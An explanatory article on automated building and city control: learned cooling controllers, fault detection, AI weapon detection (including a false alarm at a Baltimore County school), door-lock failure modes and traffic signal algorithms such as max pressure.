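In many large buildings, cooling runs on a timetable. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a hotel where chillers, pumps and cooling towers ran at set times with fixed setpoints, even in mild weather when some of the equipment could have been off. Software can instead learn from a building's sensor records how much energy different commands would use, and then choose among them. Google's data centres, where cooling protects servers instead of people, are an early and often-quoted example.

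### Google's data centres

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the software could avoid recommendations that would break operating limits. The developers switched the recommendations on and off at one live data centre and reported that cooling used 40% less energy when the recommendations were on.

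This amounted to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used for everything except computing. If a data centre has a PUE of 1.12, the overhead is 0.12, and cutting it by 15% brings the PUE to about 1.10. The site then saves less than 2% of its energy. Data Centre Magazine (2026) applies the 40% figure to Google's entire fleet and reports the 15% as an improvement in overall PUE, which is a much larger claim than Evans and Gao made.

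At first the software ran in advisory mode, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported. Operators found it too much work to carry out the recommendations, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, and asked for automation. By August 2018 the software was controlling cooling directly at several data centres, in supervised mode. Each cycle has the same steps:

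1. Every five minutes, the software, which runs in the cloud, collects a snapshot from the sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from many combinations of commands.
3. The software discards combinations that it is unsure about or that would break the operators' limits, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The local control system checks the chosen commands against its own limits before carrying them out.

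If the software violates a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the site's ordinary rules.

Gamble and Gao report a saving of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. The baseline was the cooling system's past performance, measured in electricity per unit of cooling. That measure allows for changes in the amount of cooling, but any savings from new equipment or better maintenance would also be counted as the software's. The 40% saving from the period when the software only gave advice came from a different test with a different baseline, so the figures don't show that direct control worked worse. Google had also restricted the software to a narrower range of commands for safety.

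Researchers disagree on whether this was reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. The two are hard to tell apart when the predictive model is learned. For example, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes its controller for a Google server floor as an RL agent in the abstract and as model-predictive control in the title.

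### Choosing among 100,000 commands

DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building management systems, then tried a similar method in ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling demand varies more in such places than in a data centre because people come and go.

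Both sites had a chiller plant. A chiller moves heat from the water that cools the building to a second water loop, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers. Making the second loop colder uses more power at the towers but less at the chillers. The ordinary control program used a fixed temperature setpoint for this loop, while the learned controller adjusted the setpoint and usually set it lower.

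Every five minutes, the controller generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 commands, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and whether 24 measured quantities would stay within their limits. The networks differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the data, so strong disagreement among them is a sign that the records contain few similar cases. The controller treats disagreement as a cost:

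```
discard command a if   μ_c(a) + σ_c(a) > limit
otherwise choose the a with the smallest   μ_E(a) + σ_E(a)
```

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions for the limited quantity c or the energy use E. Suppose one command has a predicted use of 500 kW with a standard deviation of 30 kW, and another has 510 kW with a standard deviation of 5 kW. The controller picks the second, because 510 + 5 is less than 500 + 30. In 5% of cases it instead tries a promising but uncertain command to gather data. Engineers retrain the networks every day with the new results.

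If no combination passed the checks, or if the controller violated a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the ordinary program took over automatically. Someone at Trane had to flip a switch to return to AI control.

People also made some of the decisions in advance by writing rules that set how many chillers ran, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Facility managers had never needed to write down all their limits before, and some of the limits they listed contradicted each other, which left the controller with no permitted command.

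The controller also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. In some cases the thermometer in a chiller read 1.1 °C higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 7.2 °C. A chiller set to 7.2 °C therefore delivered water at 6.1 °C, colder than necessary. The controller saved energy by raising the setpoint to 8.3 °C, which brought the water in the shared pipe to exactly 7.2 °C. This would have been a mistake if the thermometer in the shared pipe had been the faulty one.

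### Measuring savings when the weather changes

A building can run only one controller at a time, so nobody can measure how much energy another would have used on the same day. Suppose a building uses 10,000 kWh for cooling in the week before a new controller starts and 8,500 kWh in the week after, which is milder. Energy use fell by 15%, but some of that drop came from the weather. A baseline fitted to older data predicts that the old controller would have used 9,000 kWh in the milder week, so the estimated saving is 500 kWh, or 5.6%. If the baseline is 8% too high, the old controller would have used about 8,330 kWh, and the new one used about 170 kWh more than that.

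Occupancy causes the same problem. If a baseline accounts for the weather but not the number of guests, a half-empty hotel looks efficient.

Luo and colleagues dealt with both by switching between the learned controller and the ordinary program every day for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, the controller used on a given weekday changed from one week to the next. They left out the two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Matching by demand also gave the learned controller little credit for simply delivering less cooling.

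The savings were 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use complex. Trane had tuned the ordinary program beforehand, so the savings over a typical, untuned plant might be larger. The two controllers broke the comfort and equipment limits at similar rates. The savings grew during the test, but this is weak evidence of learning because the team was also fixing software and the weather was getting cooler.

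The controller saved least in hot weather and at high demand, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves it few choices. Power grids are often short of electricity at those times, so an average saving of 9% may do little to reduce the evening peak. In 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still classed this work as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

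### Two controllers in one house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) compared MPC and RL in the same occupied house in Indiana, running each controller for about a month (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). The 208 m² house dates from the 1920s and has a heat pump with electric backup heating. Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead with the same simple type of thermal model and sent the thermostat a new setpoint every hour. The MPC controller's model stayed fixed, while the RL controller adjusted its model and its priorities as it ran. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C otherwise, an average of 19.5 °C.

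To allow for the weather, the researchers fitted a line to each controller's daily energy use:

```
daily energy = b · (9.8 °C − average outdoor temperature)
```

The slope b was 5.25 kWh per degree for the ordinary thermostat, 4.29 for MPC and 4.14 for RL. On a day averaging 0 °C, the lines give about 51, 42 and 41 kWh, respectively. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Thermostat | MPC | RL |
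|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Saving, allowing for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Saving, allowing for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| People predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Both controllers saved energy, but the test doesn't show which saved more. RL saved an estimated 2.8 percentage points more than MPC, with a 95% interval running from 25 points in favour of RL to almost 20 points in favour of MPC. Testing for many more days would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for the two-year gap between the tests. MPC ran in early 2023 and RL in early 2025, while all the thermostat data came from the first of those winters. Any change in the household's habits over the two years would show up as a difference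 between the controllers.

Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. To remove this effect, Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so that only more efficient heating counted as a saving. RL's apparent saving fell by more than half and MPC's by more than a third. This put MPC ahead of RL, although the difference between them was still not statistically significant.

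The last row of the table uses a standard formula to predict the percentage of people who would find a room uncomfortable. Practitioners usually accept up to 10%. The researchers assumed constant clothing and activity, so the result depended only on temperature. The occupants could also report discomfort, and did so three times during the RL month. Two of these reports came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that hour, so a controller can follow the requested temperatures perfectly and still leave people cold.

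### Safe starts and engineering time

The first report, on the second day, shows how hard it is to start a learning controller safely. The reinforcement learning controller began by imitating the ordinary thermostat, using a month of old records. But the thermostat had mostly held one temperature, so the records contained little information about how quickly the house warms up. Several versions of the model predicted the temperature well but seriously underestimated the effect of the heating. The researchers chose a version that was less accurate but copied the thermostat's behaviour more closely.

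The controller still started with almost no weight on reaching the desired temperature, and the house got cold. It corrected most of this within a day or two, partly because the researchers set it to update every two hours on the first day instead of once a night. A safety layer blocked setpoints below 17 °C for both controllers, which prevented dangerous cold but could not make the house comfortable.

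Deliberately varying the temperature would have given the model more useful data, but it would also have disturbed the occupants and made the system behave less like their familiar thermostat at first. After a month, most of the learned values were still changing, and one implied that sunshine cools the house.

The RL controller lost about seven days to five interruptions caused by failures in the internet connection or the measuring equipment. Such failures are worse for a controller that learns, because if a command never reaches the thermostat but the software records it as carried out, the controller learns from an action that did not happen. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

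Setting up a new house would take an estimated nine engineer-days with model predictive control (MPC) and six with reinforcement learning (RL), including four days for sensors and connections in either case. These figures are a judgement, since the first installation took far longer. MPC took about 190 days of student work, most of it on infrastructure, and RL took 45 days using the same infrastructure. In the United States, an engineer-day can cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home saves in several years. At that price, neither method pays for itself in an ordinary house, so the cost of installation matters more than the choice of method.

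### Cooling valves in two hotels

Installation would cost less if the controller could learn a building by itself. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns on one small computer in each building. It is meant to control the valves that let chilled water into a hotel's air-conditioning units, but it has not yet controlled any. Since 19 September 2026, it has run "in shadow" on 104 units at one hotel, meaning it records its commands while the ordinary control system operates the valves.

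The first of its three parts, a forecaster, predicts each unit's next temperature reading every five minutes, then adjusts itself slightly when the reading arrives. In a replay of three months of hotel data, its average error was 0.37 °C for air-handling units, 0.39 °C for fresh-air units and 0.11 °C for the small fan-coil units. Temperatures barely change in five minutes, so predicting no change might be almost as accurate, but Ali and colleagues do not give that comparison. A system that always learns can also learn from a broken sensor, so the software rejects or limits implausible readings and restricts how much the model can change in any one cycle.

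The second part, the RL agent, reads 21 inputs for each unit, including temperature, humidity, energy use and weather, and proposes a valve opening from 0 to 100%. Its reward falls when the temperature is more than 0.5 °C from the target and when energy use exceeds a set level. The designers gave no bonus for using less energy than that level, because the agent could have collected it by keeping the valve closed while the rooms overheated.

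Fixed rules, which learning cannot change, limit what the agent can do. A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so it needs at least 50 minutes to go from closed to fully open. A unit can leave shadow operation after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or if an operator approves. It returns to shadow operation automatically when the measured rate reaches 60%. These thresholds seem lenient for rooms with paying guests. The software sends commands to a valve only if the unit is registered as live.

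The third part is a baseline, a regression that estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under ordinary control. It relies mostly on each day's temperature and humidity, and was fitted only to days when the ordinary system was in control. Over 46 days not used to fit it, its total was within 0.07% of actual consumption, although errors on single days were much larger and largely cancelled out. On another test period, its bias was 7.85%, above its 5% limit for systematic error, because the building had started to use more energy in similar weather. A bias of that size could hide most of a 10% saving or make a saving appear where there was none.

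Ali and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within 5 percentage points, with only 68% confidence. Measuring a 5% saving with the same relative precision would take about four months. They tested the baseline at a different hotel from the one where the agent runs in shadow mode.

No savings or effect on comfort have been measured yet. In the shadow run, the agent generally proposed more cooling when rooms were warmer. For the fan-coil units, it tended to jump between extremes instead of choosing moderate positions. The fans in these units were off in 23% of cycles, although the training data had treated them as always on. The planned comparison of energy consumption could not start because the meter needed repair.

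The developers disclose all this, and they fixed the pass marks for the next stage in advance. But they also designed the agent, chose the pass marks and built the baseline against which its energy savings will be measured. In their table of earlier systems, they do not credit the work of Luo and colleagues with verifying savings, although that team alternated controllers for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues were also evaluating their own product, using a baseline that Trane supplied. An outside evaluator could set the baseline and comfort limits before the trial and take readings from a meter that the developers do not control.

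### Why simulated savings shrink in real buildings

Ali and colleagues report that deep RL for buildings has a decade of simulation results but only a few real deployments. They cite surveys from 2020 and 2021 and a 2023 list of open questions, which already described the gap between simulation and deployment and the cost of modelling each building. Evidence from homes has grown slowly since then. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of peer-reviewed field trials of RL in homes before the Indiana test, across four studies, one of which accounted for 30 days.

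Simulators usually let the controller command heat or power directly. In Indiana, the controllers planned the heat pump's power use but could only send a thermostat setpoint in half-degree steps. The thermostat measured the temperature at a different spot from the controllers' sensor and often stopped the heating earlier than planned. Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where the two best controllers saved around 50% and many failures came from communication errors rather than the algorithms.

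A simulator built from a building's own records can also get cause and effect wrong. The first version of the hotel agent trained in a simulator that looked up the most similar past moments. In those records, the valves are open when rooms are hot, because the ordinary controller opens them to cool the rooms. On some units the simulator had learned only that open valves and hot rooms go together, so it did not reproduce the cooling effect of opening a valve. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell when the valve opened, although it rose in the real data. The developers report that one simulated unit used about 10% less energy with fewer comfort violations, but they present this only as a result about the simulator.

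Luo and colleagues had met the same problem. Their ordinary program issued nearly the same commands every day, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand and ignored the commands. The networks' average error was still low. The team discovered the fault by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as engineers expected, for instance when a second chiller switched off at low demand. It then removed many of the inputs and trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, although the ordinary program had produced about ten times as much.

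The second version of the hotel agent learns without a simulator, using the day's recorded commands and their results each night. A penalty keeps it close to the policy already in use. The penalty makes one bad night of learning less dangerous, but it also slows the agent's progress towards a better way of cooling the hotel.

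## Automated maintenance and security in buildings

A controller can set a valve correctly and still waste energy because the valve leaks. Occupants often don't notice such faults. If a leaking heating valve warms the air in a duct, for example, the cooling system works harder to keep the room at its setpoint. According to *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026), a fault can waste up to 40% of the energy used for heating and cooling.

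Software now searches sensor records for faults and camera images for weapons. In both cases, much of the difficulty is deciding what to do about an alarm that is probably false.

### Telling a fault from a cold week

Fault detection software uses a model of normal operation to predict a measurement, and raises an alarm when the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. *Prototype of a commissioning-friendly fault detection tool for residential heat pumps* describes a model that needs as few as three fault-free days to learn how warm the water leaving a heat pump should be. The software calculates three measures of each day's deviation and raises an alarm if any is too large. In records from 12 real heat pumps, it missed no faults on eight, but averaged 3.9 days of false alarms per system.

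A deviation does not reveal its cause. The equipment or a sensor may have failed, or people may be using the building differently. Simple physics can help to separate these cases. Take a house on a district heating network, in which a utility pipes hot water to many buildings. The heat delivered is proportional to the amount of water times its drop in temperature, so each cause leaves a different pattern:

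| Situation | Water per day | Temperature drop | Heat according to the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 1.0 m³ | 30 °C | 35 kWh |
| Faulty heating equipment | 2.0 m³ | 15 °C | 35 kWh |
| Colder week | 1.5 m³ | 30 °C | 52 kWh |
| Return thermometer reads 15 °C too high | 1.0 m³ | 15 °C | 17 kWh |

A house with faulty equipment gets the same heat as before but needs twice as much water. If the thermometer is faulty instead, the meter shows half the heat although the house is just as warm. Real records are harder to interpret, since a thermometer can also fail during a cold week.

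Software can also run deliberate tests on equipment. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues describe a test of nine units that regulate the air supply to rooms in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*. The software moved each unit's damper fully open, fully closed and half open, and checked the airflow. If air still flows past a closed damper, the damper may leak, the airflow sensor may be wrong, or the software may be reading the wrong data point, so a person still has to find the cause. In one building described in *Field measurement-based validation of fault diagnostics for commercial building HVAC systems* (2022), diagnostic software classified all 27 carbon dioxide sensors as faulty, but an inspection showed that the building had no such sensors.

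### When a visit pays for itself

An alarm is worth acting on if the expected loss exceeds the cost of the visit:

```
send a technician if   p · C > c
```

Here p is the probability of failure, C is the cost of the failure and c is the cost of the visit. If a $200 visit prevents a $10,000 failure, the threshold is 200 / 10,000 = 2%. At exactly 2%, the visits break even although 49 out of 50 are unnecessary. The rule holds only if a visit always prevents the failure. If the technician finds the problem only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%.

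Many detectors produce a ranking instead of a probability. Bugajski, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating*, tested one on 1,522 six-month records from household heat meters in Aalborg, Denmark, 648 of which ended with a customer reporting a fault. The detector looked for abrupt changes in the water's flow and temperature drop, and ignored changes within the normal variation of the previous 30 days. It ranked cases highest when the flow rose and the temperature drop shrank.

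The program flagged 407 cases in this way, and 331 of them (81%) had a reported fault. A ranking based only on the probability and direction of each change did much worse. Of the other factors, the size of the change and the comparison with the previous 30 days mattered most. The confirmations come from old service records, as nobody visited the homes in response to the alarms. Some of the other 76 cases may have had faults that no customer reported.

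The share of alarms that were correct, 81% in this sample, would probably be much lower in ordinary service, because 43% of the sample's records had a reported fault. The program flagged 51% of those records and 9% of the others. If 20 out of 1,000 homes had a fault, it would flag about 10 of them and 85 of the other 980, so only about 11% of the alarms would be correct, which is still well above the 2% threshold.

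However, poor cooling of the water rarely causes a sudden $10,000 loss. In flagged homes with a reported fault, the network typically circulated an extra 1.2 m³ of water a day that delivered no heat. The extra flow increases pumping and heat losses, but Bugajski and colleagues do not estimate the financial cost.

They do estimate how many visits a utility could avoid. In a subset of 965 records, 91 with a reported fault, they combined their ranking with utilities' existing check for small temperature drops. A utility using both would find half of the faults in the first 59 visits, compared with 77 using the existing check alone. Another 159 visits would raise the share to 90%, with about 23% of those visits finding a fault. Only about 1% of the remaining 747 visits would find one, so a utility with a 2% threshold would stop somewhere in that group.

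The largest rise in flow typically came 11 days before the customer's report. A live program would give less warning than that, because it needs later readings to confirm a change. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) also points out that early detection does not suit every type of failure.

### Faults that software can correct

Some faults are wrong settings, which software can change without a technician. Granderson and colleagues report on such programs in 44 buildings in the United States, Canada and Australia. In one test, a program checked 250 units against the owner's temperature policy and found 30 cases of setpoints outside the permitted range. In two zones, the cooling setpoint was too low in the early morning, and the program had corrected it by 7:30 am.

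Other corrections run in approval mode. Maintenance staff sometimes lock a valve in one position while they look for a problem, and may forget to release it. In another test, such an override had left a chilled-water valve partly open since the previous afternoon, and the program released the valve after an operator agreed. The model of normal operation does not show whether an override is deliberate, which is a good reason to leave this decision to staff.

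Programs that continuously adjust setpoints usually exchange data with the building every five minutes. They should also send a regular signal to confirm the connection. If the signal stops, the building's own control program takes over.

These tests lasted only hours or days, so Granderson and colleagues report no energy savings from them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Energy Analytics are Key to Building Energy and Cost Savings* (2020) gives a median saving of 9% for installations with fault detection. Language models are further from routine use. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) found no study that had used them for fault diagnosis in a pilot or daily operation.

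### Ten false alarms a day

An unnecessary maintenance visit costs a few hundred dollars, but a false security alarm can bring armed police. The simplest automated security is access control, in which a reader checks a card against a list and unlocks the door if the card is valid. Camera analysis is less certain because the software must estimate from an image whether an object is a weapon. Either system can trigger automatic locking. Omnilert, which sells gun detection for existing cameras, claims its software can notify police or lock doors, according to the Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023).

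Suppose 10,000 people enter a group of buildings every day and the detector raises a false alarm for 0.1% of them. That makes ten false alarms a day, however rare real weapons are. The probability that an alarm is real depends on the base rate b, the share of entries that involve a weapon:

```
P(weapon | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))
```

Here s is the share of weapons that the detector finds and f is its false-alarm rate. If somebody brings a weapon once every 1,000 days, b is one in ten million. Even if the detector finds every weapon, there are 10,000 false alarms for each real alarm. If a reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms, 100 still remain for each real one.

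The rule for maintenance visits also applies to security alarms, with a different threshold for each response. Looking at a picture takes seconds, so it can be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 10,000 is real. Sending armed officers can get somebody hurt, so it needs much stronger evidence.

Some real systems have far higher alarm rates. Baltimore's city school district uses Evolv walk-through scanners in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert, mostly for laptops, cans and drink containers. This averages about 155 alerts per school each morning.

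The scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the report. A district official suggested that the scanners deter pupils from bringing weapons. But the numbers would be the same if few pupils carried weapons anyway or if the scanners missed some. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed several times to detect weapons in schools.

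### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, a separate school district, uses Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. Under the written procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the system runs in approval mode. When the software detects a possible gun, trained safety staff review the image, then either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it and take no further action. Principals receive the alerts and cancellations only for information.

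On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos, waiting for a ride after football practice. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
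| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him, as he told WMAR-2 News in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message with the cancellation. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds.

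The safety staff had correctly cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal called. But the principal could still open it, and the call to the police bypassed the staff's procedure.

An earlier human check had also failed. *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that Omnilert told CBS News its own staff had verified the image and sent it to the district within seconds. The company said lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general found that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert. Two reviewers looking at the same misleading image can easily make the same mistake, so a second review may remove fewer false alarms than the reviewer's usual error rate suggests.

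Allen, who is Black, and his family had raised the question of racial bias in the system. The inspector general found none, noting that the system does not consider race, but Allen's grandfather still disputes the finding. Comparing false-alarm rates between racial groups of pupils would test for bias more directly, because software can make more errors for one group even if race is not an input.

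Most of the changes that followed concerned training and procedures. The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Principals with concerns must now contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. An app that replaced a cancelled alert with a clear notice would be more reliable than a procedure that a principal has to remember under stress.

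In November 2026 the district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). By then four students had sued the district, the police and the company. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, their suit alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the officers had the picture but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. The students want the court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols.

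The founder of VOLT AI, a competitor of Omnilert, told The Banner in *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools* that he did not believe such an incident would happen with his system, because a person examines each event before the company contacts a school or emergency services. Omnilert's staff had also checked the Kenwood image before forwarding it.

### Which way a door should fail

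An electric lock needs a safe state, the position it takes when its power or controller fails. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked. Electromagnetic locks are fail-safe because only the current holds the door shut. Fire safety requires doors to unlock so that people can escape, but unlocked doors also let intruders in.

Many doors have a fail-secure lock, which keeps the outside locked when the power fails, and a mechanical handle that always opens the door from the inside. An electromagnetic lock holds the door shut from both sides, so it has to release in an emergency, even if that also lets an intruder in.

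Stairwell doors are harder to control. People escaping down a smoky staircase may need to get back onto another floor, so the doors may have to unlock from the stair side too. They should still stay latched, because an unlatched fire door can swing open and let smoke through.

Building codes keep the most important of these decisions away from predictive software. The International Building Code, on which most US states base their rules, generally requires exit doors to open from the inside without a key or special knowledge. Where a sensor releases an electrically locked exit, the door must also unlock if the power fails or the fire alarm goes off. A button beside the door must cut the lock's power independently of other electronics, so it would still work if somebody had hijacked the access-control software. Some buildings may delay the opening of an exit door, usually for 15 seconds, but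 a fire alarm or power failure must cancel the delay. Prisons and some hospital wards have separate rules, because staff there may have to keep people in.

Software can lock a school's outer doors against people coming in, but it generally must not stop people inside from leaving. Even when classroom doors lock against an intruder, staff must be able to open them from outside with a key or similar means. A false alarm would therefore mostly delay people indoors. Automatic locking is more serious for people outside, because it could leave them there with the attacker if the alarm is real.

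## Traffic signal timing, from adaptive systems to Google's Green Light

Traffic lights, like electrically locked exits, rely on simple hardware for their most important safety rule. A separate device detects green lights that would send streams of traffic into each other. Software can decide almost everything else about the timing, using methods that range from a fixed timetable to neural networks.

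### Cycle, green split and offset

A set of traffic lights runs through a list of phases, each of which gives green to movements that don't conflict. The cycle is the time taken to run every phase once, and the green split is how that time is divided among them. A 60-second cycle might give the main road 32 seconds of green and the side street 18, with 5 seconds of yellow and red after each. The changeovers would then take up 10 of every 60 seconds. A 120-second cycle would halve the share of time lost, but a driver who just missed the green would wait longer.

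The offset is the delay between the start of green at one intersection and at the next. If the next light is 420 metres away, a car at 50 km/h gets there in about 30 seconds, so an offset of 30 seconds gives it a green wave. Cars going the other way that leave the second light as it turns green reach the first one 30 seconds later, a minute after its own green began. With a 60-second cycle, the first light is just turning green again. With a 90-second cycle and 50 seconds of green, the cars wait 30 seconds at a red light. A timing change that helps one intersection can therefore delay traffic at its neighbours.

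Cities control signal timing in three main ways, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*. Fixed-time lights follow a schedule that engineers base on traffic counts. Vehicle-actuated lights have detectors, usually under the road surface, and can extend a green while cars keep arriving or skip a phase when nobody is waiting. Adaptive systems measure traffic at several intersections and keep recalculating the timing. Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told the magazine that only 4 to 5% of US signals are adaptive. According to 2014 figures, the most common adaptive systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per intersection.

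### SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac

Adaptive control is much older than the current interest in AI. SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney, were in use by the early 1980s. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University, began running in Pittsburgh in 2012.

| System | What it measures | What it changes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT | Traffic passing detectors well before the stop line, from which it predicts queues | Split, offset and cycle, a few seconds at a time | Split before each phase change, offset once per cycle, cycle length every few minutes |
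| SCATS | How fully traffic uses each green, from detectors at the stop line | Cycle, split and offset | About once per cycle |
| Surtrac | Approaching vehicles, plus the traffic that neighbouring intersections expect to send | Order and length of the next phases | About every second |

SCOOT and SCATS collect data from across the network and send new settings back to each intersection, so a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) estimates that they cut travel time by up to 10–20% when engineers have calibrated them properly. Surtrac computes signal timing at each intersection and continually replans for the vehicles it detects approaching, much like model predictive control.

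All three run unattended from one phase to the next. Engineers set the limits beforehand and can change them later, but nobody approves each green signal.

### The max-pressure rule

An intersection can also manage without a forecast. The max-pressure rule gives green to the phase with the most cars waiting and the most room ahead. Tassiulas and Ephremides devised it in 1992 for sending data through radio networks, and two research groups adapted it to traffic lights about twenty years later. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, give the general form:

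```
weight of a movement = cars waiting − Σ (share of cars × queue)    over the queues on the road ahead
pressure of a phase  = Σ (weight × saturation flow)                over the movements it serves
```

The share is the proportion of cars that will join each queue on the next road, and the saturation flow is the rate at which cars can cross the stop line on green. At every step, the controller picks the phase with the highest pressure.

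Suppose direction A has 12 cars waiting and 10 on the road ahead, while direction B has 7 waiting and 1 ahead. If cars can leave both queues at the same rate, A's pressure is 12 − 10 = 2 and B's is 7 − 1 = 6, so B gets green although its queue is shorter. If a second lane let cars leave A twice as fast, A's pressure would rise to 4, and B would still get green.

The difference matters because of how the rule spreads traffic over the network. One measure of congestion is the sum of the squares of all queue lengths, which counts one long queue as worse than several short ones. Moving a car from A's queue of 12 to the queue of 10 ahead changes the two squares from 144 + 100 to 121 + 121, a reduction of 2. Moving a car from B's queue of 7 to the queue of 1 ahead changes them from 49 + 1 to 36 + 4, a reduction of 10. Mathematicians used this sum to prove that max pressure, which needs no forecast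 or central computer, keeps average queues bounded for any demand within the network's capacity.

But the proof assumes that roads can hold any number of cars, that cars reach the next queue instantly, that each turn has its own queue, and that the share of cars making each turn stays constant. Real roads can fill up. Al Asif and colleagues simulated a case in which the leftmost lane of the next road was jammed while its other lanes were fairly clear. Because the pressure calculation averaged across the lanes, the phase's pressure stayed high even though the first car in the queue could not move and blocked everyone behind it.

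Later versions close a phase when the road ahead is full, or give more weight to cars near the stop line than to those far away. The review compared six versions in a simulation of 64 intersections. The version that used vehicle positions had the lowest delay in most cases, but it also needed the most data. The best interval between decisions differed widely among versions, so comparing them at a single interval could easily favour the wrong version.

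Most of the evidence for max pressure control comes from simulation. In one field trial, a version based on travel times cut them by 4% compared with optimised fixed-time control. A related method, tested at seven intersections in India and Indonesia, generally reduced delays compared with fixed-time control. However, it wasn't true max pressure control because it didn't account for the traffic ahead.

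### Whose waiting counts

The original rule counts vehicles, so it gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one person in it and ignores pedestrians. One correction multiplies each movement's weight by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. If one of the 12 vehicles in direction A is a bus with 45 people, and every car in either direction carries one person, the average for A is 56 / 12, or about 4.7, which raises its pressure from 2 to 9.3. B stays at 6, so A now gets green. Traffic on the road ahead is still counted in vehicles, because a full bus takes up no more space than an empty one.

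One version of the rule for pedestrians forces a crossing to open once people may have waited a set time. In simulations, a shorter limit cut pedestrians' delay substantially but made drivers wait longer. Another version adds the number of waiting pedestrians to the pressure, scaled down because a crossing can clear many people at once. It gave a lower total delay per person than the time limit, but it requires a count or estimate of the people waiting at the kerb.

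Some systems give buses priority without changing the rest of the timing. San Jose, California, uses software from the company Lyt to hold a green light a little longer for an approaching bus or shorten its red, according to Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster*. The 20% figure comes from the city.

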